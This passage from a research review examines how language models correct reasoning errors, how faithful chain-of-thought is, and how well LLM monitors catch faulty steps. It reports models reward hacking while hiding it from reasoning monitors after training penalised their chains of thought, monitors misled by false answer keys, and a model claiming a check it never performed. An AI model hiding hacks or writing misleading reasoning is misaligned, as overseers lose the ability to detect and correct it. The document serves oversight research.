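Yee and colleagues call a recovery "faithful" if the text reasonably supports the answer. They did not test whether the model used that text to reach the answer, so a faithful recovery could still contain a correction that had no effect on the answer. Their unfaithful recoveries correspond closely to silent recovery.

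The researchers raised the chosen number by either 1 or 101 to vary how obvious the error was. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems on which each model recovered.

| Model | Faithful, small error | Faithful, large error | Unfaithful, small error | Unfaithful, large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.7 | 81.1 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.7 | 1.8 | 65.0 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 | 7.0 | 29.2 | 72.3 |

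All three models recovered more often from the larger errors, but only GPT-4 did so mainly by correcting them in the text. The other two mostly continued with the right values without mentioning the wrong ones.

Another experiment, on GPT-4 only, varied the evidence for the right value. In a copying error, the right number appears earlier in the question or the solution. In a calculation error, the wrong number is a new result, as with 86. In a propagated error, the text has already repeated the wrong result. Averaged over four sets of problems, faithful recoveries fell from 66% for copying errors to 57% for calculation errors and 17% for propagated errors. Unfaithful recoveries varied much less, at 31%, 20% and 25% respectively, although the sets differed widely. More than half of GPT-4's recoveries from propagated errors were therefore unfaithful.

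When the prompt told Llama 3 to notice and fix any mistakes, faithful recoveries became more common, but the overall recovery rate didn't detectably change. The instruction seems to have changed what the model wrote about its recoveries more than whether it recovered, so at least some of the written corrections probably accompanied recoveries that would have happened anyway.

Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries come from distinct mechanisms. Their results are compatible with this, but also with a single recovery process and a separate tendency to comment on it. Larger errors increased both kinds of recovery in Llama 3, which is an exception to their summary that whatever increased one kind decreased the other.

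### Silent corrections that nobody planted

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for silent corrections in unedited solutions. Five models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered about 23,000 mathematics and physics questions. A language model then searched the correct solutions for mistakes that a later step had fixed without comment.

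It flagged at most 0.12% of the correct solutions to GSM8K problems, and between 0.2% and 2.1% of those on the two other sets. In one case, GPT-4o had to find the number of bananas in a basket, which was twice the 70 already eaten. It wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y, then two steps later used y = 2 × 70 without mentioning the error.

Arcuschin and colleagues report a negative result, having found no evidence of silent correction beyond cases where the model had probably seen the problem in training. A memorised answer could explain how a model gets past its own mistake, but the evidence for memorisation is weak. The questions were old enough to have been in the training data, but the researchers' examples of models recalling problems come from a different competition. The banana equation could equally be a notation error that the model never relied on.

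The low rates suggest that silent correction is uncommon when these models solve fairly standard problems. This is compatible with the high rates Yee and colleagues found, because planted errors are often easier to recover from than a model's own. Arcuschin's search left out reasoning models.

In the same study, Arcuschin and colleagues describe the reverse problem, where a model mentions a check that the text doesn't contain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n of 2 or more. The answer was right, but one failed example doesn't prove it. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

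### The last answer in the text

Tests that edit reasoning can also give misleading results because of where the answer appears. Solutions in standard datasets often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) gave small open models finished GSM8K solutions and asked for the answer. Replacing the steps in the final third of the solution with errors lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. This suggests that the last steps matter most.

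As a control, Garcia removed the final answer line and kept all the reasoning. The same kind of damage then lowered accuracy by just 4 points, so most of the original effect had come from corrupting the stated answer.

Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
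| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line had the larger effect, but the reasoning also mattered. When the answer line was wrong, sound reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger.

The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer 59% of the time when it appeared at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a heading before the question.

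The problem is less common in more capable models. When the reasoning was right but the last line was wrong, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the last line 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B followed it 1% of the time. Garcia didn't test any of the largest models.

The criticism applies only partly to Lanham and colleagues. Garcia ran a similar test on GSM8K, which they had not used, and edited steps inside a finished solution. In the original test, the model wrote the rest of the solution after the mistake. It may have copied its final answer from the last line, but then the mistake could change the answer only by first changing that line.

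The written steps clearly helped Qwen2.5-3B reach the answer in Garcia's tests. When Garcia cut off the model's own solutions and asked for the answer immediately, the model was right 2% of the time after the first step, 14% after the second and 56% after the complete solution. So Garcia's results also don't show that a model ignores its reasoning while writing it.

In the pen problem, therefore, a researcher can't test the correction by changing its 96 and leaving "The answer is £162" below it. A small model might copy the £162, and the correction would wrongly appear to have no effect.

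### Do models use their own checks?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps. They altered the numbers in a step, asked for the answer straight away, and recorded how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier text intact and once with its numbers altered too:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier text intact| + |effect with earlier text altered|)

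Suppose a model has solved the pen problem correctly and adds the check "12 × 8 is indeed 96". If the earlier text is left intact, altering the check lowers the probability of £162 from 95% to 90%, an effect of 0.05. If the earlier numbers are altered too, it lowers the probability from 60% to 10%, an effect of 0.5. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.275. The check made little difference to this answer, but it could have corrected the answer if the earlier numbers had been wrong.

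On problems from the MATH set, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, scored 0.005 or less, compared with nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative, and some were self-checks. In one example, the check was correct, but when the researchers altered the earlier numbers, the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

These percentages probably overstate how much of the text does nothing. Early in a long solution, a model may be unable to name the answer whether or not the latest step is right, so even an essential step can score close to zero. This could partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. The problem should be smaller for corrections near the end of a solution.

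*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes on hidden states to track which answer a model favoured as it wrote, then compared shifts in the probe's confidence with the timing of written reconsiderations. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, reconsiderations were twice as common in the steps following a large shift as elsewhere. On GPQA-D, a set of harder science questions, there was no significant relationship. The MMLU result suggests that reconsiderations often accompany real changes in the favoured answer, and that some of these changes begin before the model writes about them.

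Reflections seldom revise an answer, but changing the reflection can change the answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that prompting for fuller reflection corrected 69.3% of the answers in cases where self-correction had failed. Some of these might have become correct on any second attempt, so 69.3% is an upper limit on the share corrected by the content of the reflection.

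### Changing an answer without writing

Some experimental models can change their answer without writing any reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden state through the same group of layers repeatedly before producing a token. Cui and Ye could stop the model after any pass and read off the probability of each possible answer.

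Cui and Ye used 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm", the right answer. They counted a switch as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row and the model later settled on another that had also led for at least three. The model backtracked in 32% of cases, and in 72% of those switches, the option it abandoned was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

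When models switched answers, the new answer was right 52% of the time. Accuracy was 34% higher with backtracking than without it, but this doesn't prove that backtracking caused the difference, because the questions may also have differed.

Cui and Ye tested only one small model with a special architecture. Ordinary language models pass each token through a fixed number of layers and rely on written tokens to reason much further. The study shows that a neural network can revise an answer without writing a correction, but not how often ordinary models do so. The researchers could also read this model's hidden revisions, because its training let them decode every intermediate state.

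### What a reader can infer

An acknowledged correction shows which claim the model has withdrawn and what replaced it. If the model has reworked every result that depended on the error, a reader can check the new argument without knowing what happened inside the network. The reader can also reasonably suspect that the correction helped change the answer, especially on a problem the model can't solve without written steps, but showing that it did requires an experiment. Even if an experiment showed this, the model's stated reason for doubting the earlier step might not be its real one.

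When a model recovers silently, the text can't show whether it recalculated the right value, remembered it or guessed, so the answer needs a separate check. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

A solution without a written correction may contain no errors, or the model may have missed one. The more often the model comments on its mistakes, the stronger the evidence that a solution without a correction is error-free. Suppose 10% of solutions contain an error, and the model writes a correction in 60% of those and, needlessly, in 5% of the others. A solution without a correction then has a 4.5% chance of containing an error. If the model writes corrections for only 10% of its faulty solutions, that chance is 9.5%, barely below the 10% rate for all solutions.

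## Can overseers rely on reasoning that corrects itself?

An overseer who reads "Correction: 12 × 8 is 96, so 81 pens are good" knows which calculation went wrong and can redo it in seconds, whereas a solution that goes straight to £162 doesn't show where the model had trouble. More broadly, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that this misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could make it less effective.

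Visible correction also makes a reader's job harder. It lengthens the text and leaves abandoned claims next to the ones the model still relies on, so the reader has to work out whether the 71 pens still count. Reflections can also make a weak argument look well tested, even though most of them just confirm the answer the model already had.

A correction can be a sign that more errors remain. Suppose half of a model's solutions are to easy problems, with an average of 0.2 errors each, and half are to hard ones, with an average of 2. Suppose also that errors occur independently and that the model openly corrects 70% of them in both groups. A solution with no corrections then has a 15% chance of still containing an error. A solution with exactly one correction has a 35% chance, because the problem is more likely to be a hard one. If the model hid the correction, any other errors would remain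 and overseers would lose the warning.

### Checking the argument or checking the answer

Long solutions take time to read, so the overseer is often another language model. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight such monitors on their 237 physics solutions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each answered 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, in numbered steps. The models made all the errors themselves. The monitors, which ranged from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, had to determine whether each solution contained a false step and, if so, identify the first one.

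The main score was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the eight monitors.

| What the monitor saw | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, without the right answer | 0.614 | 20% |
| The whole solution, without the right answer | 0.637 | 26% |
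| The whole solution and the right answer, labelled unverified | 0.712 | 29% |
| The whole solution and the right answer, labelled correct | 0.796 | 38% |
| The same, but with the answer revealed after a first verdict | 0.783 | 42% |

Monitors seem to check reasoning much better when they know the right answer, but a program that only compared final answers would do better still on the main score, balanced accuracy. Of the 107 faulty solutions, it would flag the 83 with wrong answers and miss the 24 with right answers. It would also pass all 130 sound solutions, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

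The monitors' improvement came largely from the same comparison. When they knew the right answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, though in such a small group this could be due to chance. The prompt had warned them that a right answer can follow a false step.

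Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false "known" answers, without changing the solutions. When the wrong answer from a faulty solution was labeled "known correct", monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without seeing an answer. Monitors passed the solution in 2 of those cases when they had the true answer, and in 98 when they had the false one.

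The reverse test paired correct solutions with a wrong "known" answer, which raised the flagging rate by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor marked a step in the middle of the solution as wrong, even though the reference labels listed no errors. False answers also misled stronger monitors. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions when given no answer, but only 19% when given a false answer that matched the solution's conclusion.

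As the researchers point out, relying on a trusted answer can be reasonable. But the resulting score isn't evidence that the monitor checked the argument. Answer keys can also be wrong without any deception. Of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that they judged wrong or physically defective. If an answer key gave £142 for the pen problem, a monitor that trusted it might well approve the 86.

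The low scores for locating errors partly reflect uncertain labels. The human annotators in the pilot often disagreed about the exact step, and their agreement rose only to 0.643 when neighbouring steps also counted as a match. On 19 solutions, the physicists and the debating models both chose the step given in the final label. Monitors located that step 38% of the time without the answer and 63% of the time with it.

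### Which errors lay behind the right answers?

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step by what the error did:

- In eight, the model repaired the error or had made it in a line of reasoning that it later dropped.
- In seven, the error was in a side claim that the answer didn't need.
- In seven, it was a calculation or algebra error that happened not to affect the result.
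- In two, the argument for the answer failed.

One of the last two was a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is added to the bridge. The model reasoned that an amplitude goes down and answered "down", which was right only because the added mass also lowers the frequency.

When monitors weren't given the right answer, they flagged the eight repaired or abandoned errors 45% of the time. Every pass counted as a miss because monitors were told to find the first false step, even if the model later repaired it. An overseer deciding whether to rely on the conclusion could reasonably pass a fully repaired solution, so these misses matter less than missing the violin error would. But the sample had only two failures like the violin error, too few to show how often monitors catch them.

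One of the repaired solutions also shows how abandoned claims can confuse a reader. The model first gave a rank (a number describing a quantum operation) as one. Several steps later it calculated the rank as d and used d from there on. The final derivation was sound, but a reader who consulted only the earlier step would get the wrong value.

### Checking each step as it appears

A monitor that has to stop an agent before it acts can't wait for the finished solution. When the monitors saw one step at a time, they did slightly worse on every measure. False alarms accumulated because a single flagged step was enough to flag the whole solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash located the first error exactly in only 28% of the faulty solutions and flagged about 82% of the sound ones. For ten-step solutions, that 82% rate would correspond to a false alarm on about 16% of correct steps. Fable 5 wrongly flagged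 only 3% of the sound solutions, or about one correct step in 300 by the same calculation.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding later steps, because the monitors also made many decisions instead of one. But models that correct themselves pose an extra problem for this kind of checking, because the monitor has to judge "12 × 8 = 86" before it can see whether the next line fixes it. The monitor can reasonably wait a step or two before interrupting if the model is only writing, but it has to check first if the model's next step is to send the customer an invoice for £142.

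### When training penalises the reasoning

Monitoring also depends on the model continuing to write down the relevant reasoning. Suppose a model writes that it will return £142 only for the tested input, and training penalizes it when a monitor detects this. The model can avoid the penalty by solving the problem honestly, or by coding the same special case without mentioning it in its reasoning. If honest work would fail the test, only the second option earns the full reward.

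Baker, Huizinga and colleagues identified this danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). As Yeadon and colleagues summarise the paper, training a model against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded the monitor. Yan and Hewitt cite four later studies with similar findings in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

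Google has since measured the effect in a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the mistake as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

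During training, terms related to reward hacking (earning the reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer included the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

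If those features track the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though hacking increased.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic wrote that the errors it found in its processes did not pose significant safety risks for a model at that level, but that more capable models would require more rigour. The 8% figure doesn't show whether the models learned to conceal anything.

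### Concealment without a penalty

Reasoning can become misleading even if training never scores it. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. By the end, the models hacked the reward in 87% of attempts on average across three tasks, compared with 5% for models trained with the right reward. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. Some answers were three times the word limit, although the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it.

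The researchers improved this by having a language model infer what the reward favoured and adding that description to the prompt during training. The models being trained began to mention the real aim in their reasoning, and monitoring scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

Anwar and colleagues tried a different remedy, a reward for reasoning that helps to predict the answer. For each attempt, they estimated

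log [P(answer | its own reasoning) / average P(answer | reasoning from each attempt)]

The average is over 16 attempts at the same problem. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. If the probability is 0.8 whichever reasoning precedes the answer, the value is zero, because a reader learns nothing specific about the answer from the reasoning.

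The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using mathematics problems where any negative answer earned the same reward as the right one. The model was also rewarded for satisfying a monitor, and it learned to write genuine-looking reasoning before a hacked answer. When the extra term was added, the model hacked less and its reasoning became more transparent. The researchers also prove a limit of the method, which is that reasoning can be informative about an answer without revealing the fault the monitor is meant to detect.

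In principle, the same term would favour a correction that leads to the answer over one that doesn't affect it. This is only a possibility, because the experiments concerned hacking.

### Would a penalty on visible errors hide them?

These results concern misconduct, and extending them to ordinary mistakes is an inference. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, and training deducts c points whenever the model admits an error. After a slip, the model reaches the right answer with probability a if it corrects the slip openly, and with probability b if it recovers silently. Silent recovery has the higher expected reward when

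b > a − c

When a = 0.95 and there is no penalty, silent recovery is the better choice only if it works more than 95% of the time. A penalty of 0.2 lowers that threshold to 75%.

Training could penalize a model for openly correcting its errors even if nobody intends it to. Some process reward models often reject solutions that contain a corrected error, so training on their scores could discourage open correction. Even a rule that deducts the same amount for a false step whether or not the model corrects it could have this effect, because admitting the error makes the false step easier for the scorer to find.

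The comparison with hacking is imperfect, though. A hack earns reward, so a model gains by keeping it and hiding it. An ordinary mistake usually lowers the chance of a right answer, so training discourages the mistake itself. A penalty might therefore reduce errors as well as hide them. A model seems most likely to hide errors where it can already recover without writing the correction. On harder problems, leaving out the correction would lead to fewer right answers.

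Researchers could test this with arithmetic, where a program can find every false step. They could train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and compare how many false steps each copy makes and what share of them it acknowledges. If the copy trained with the penalty made fewer false steps and acknowledged the same share of them, the penalty would have done what its designers wanted.

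Models may also write down less of their reasoning. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported a debate over whether OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". If a model makes and fixes a mistake without writing it down, an overseer has no correction to read.

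### How people respond

There is little direct evidence on how seeing an AI correct itself affects people's trust and accuracy. Most relevant studies test how people respond to reasoning in general or to other kinds of correction.

*ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display AI models' reasoning, comes closest to answering this question. Some participants felt more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations, but most others trusted a result more when they could follow how the model had reached it. The study can't show which group judged better, because the questions were easy. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the plain text, and 16 and 17 with the two visual displays.

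*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used a more demanding test. Participants, 25 in each condition, had something to gain from judging an AI's answers correctly. The study defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 64.5% of its answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. People who saw a summary accepted 58.5%, and 43.6% of those were wrong. In both conditions, about a quarter of all answers were wrong but accepted. False trust was lowest when people saw points both for and against an answer. An honest correction also gives the reader a point against the model's work, but the study did not test corrections.

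Reasoning can also persuade people when they have good grounds to disagree. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information. They still agreed with it 81.7% of the time when they saw extensive reasoning and 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning, compared with 77.3% when they saw none. The length of a self-correcting solution may therefore matter less than whether it shows any reasoning.

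*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in the reasoning that people read. Their trust in it depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and people who agreed more found fewer errors. Similarly, having a reason to accept the conclusion made the monitors in Yeadon's experiments less likely to find fault with the steps.

The wording of a correction probably matters too. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated a statement's accuracy from 1 to 5 before and after reading a model's response to it. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that a false statement was inaccurate. The study looked in particular at indirect wording and at responses that mixed disagreement with affirmation. The models were responding to other people's statements, but a vague "let me double-check that figure" could leave readers equally unsure whether a model had withdrawn a figure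 of its own.

Robot studies offer less direct evidence. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, users' trust fell after a wearable robot made gripping errors, even though the users corrected most of them themselves. In *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions*, a robot tried a new expression whenever someone disliked the first, and ratings were lower when it retried. But only people who were already dissatisfied saw a retry, so the retry may not have lowered the ratings.

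A direct experiment would show people the same final argument with and without an earlier error and its correction, and would include some incomplete repairs and wrong answers. The design of *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) includes most of the measurements this would need. Participants identify the step that contains an error, the step where the reasoning changes approach, and the step that leads most directly to the answer. They also rate how much they would rely on the reasoning. The experiment would need to measure accuracy as well as trust, because a fall in trust is useful only if people become more sceptical of answers that are wrong.

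### What a correction record should contain

These findings suggest what a model should report when it corrects itself. The example is again the pen problem.

| Part of the record | Example | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The error | Step 1 gave 12 × 8 as 86. | Which claim the model has withdrawn |
| The evidence against it | 10 × 8 is 80 and 2 × 8 is 16, which makes 96. | Whether the claim was really wrong |
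| The repair | 12 × 8 = 96. | What replaces the claim |
| Later steps rechecked | 71 pens becomes 81, and £142 becomes £162. The 15 broken pens and the £2 price stay the same. | Whether anything still depends on the error |

Naming the faulty step helps because monitors are poor at finding it. The evidence has to concern that step. If the model wrote only "The answer should be £162", an overseer would know that something was wrong, but not that the error was in the multiplication. The overseer might also fall back on the kind of answer-matching that misled the monitors. A recalculation, a failed test or a line from the original question is better evidence, because the overseer can check it without trusting the model's conclusion.

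The list of rechecked steps is the easiest part for a model to leave out, but overseers can use it to spot an incomplete repair. It can also save them a lot of reading. If a 40-step solution has an error in step 8, and only five later steps depend on it, an overseer can check the repair by reading six steps instead of 33. This works only if the list is complete, so software should search the steps not on the list for any value the model has withdrawn.

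It is best to keep the record separate from the final argument. Overseers can then read a clean version of the argument to see which claims the model kept, and check the record to see where it had trouble. The original text should also remain available, because the model writes the record and may get it wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, once referred to a "careful examination" that its solution didn't contain.

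An agent's record also needs to cover what happened outside the text. If the agent has already told a customer that the pens cost £142, the correction is incomplete until the record includes that message and shows whether the agent has sent another.
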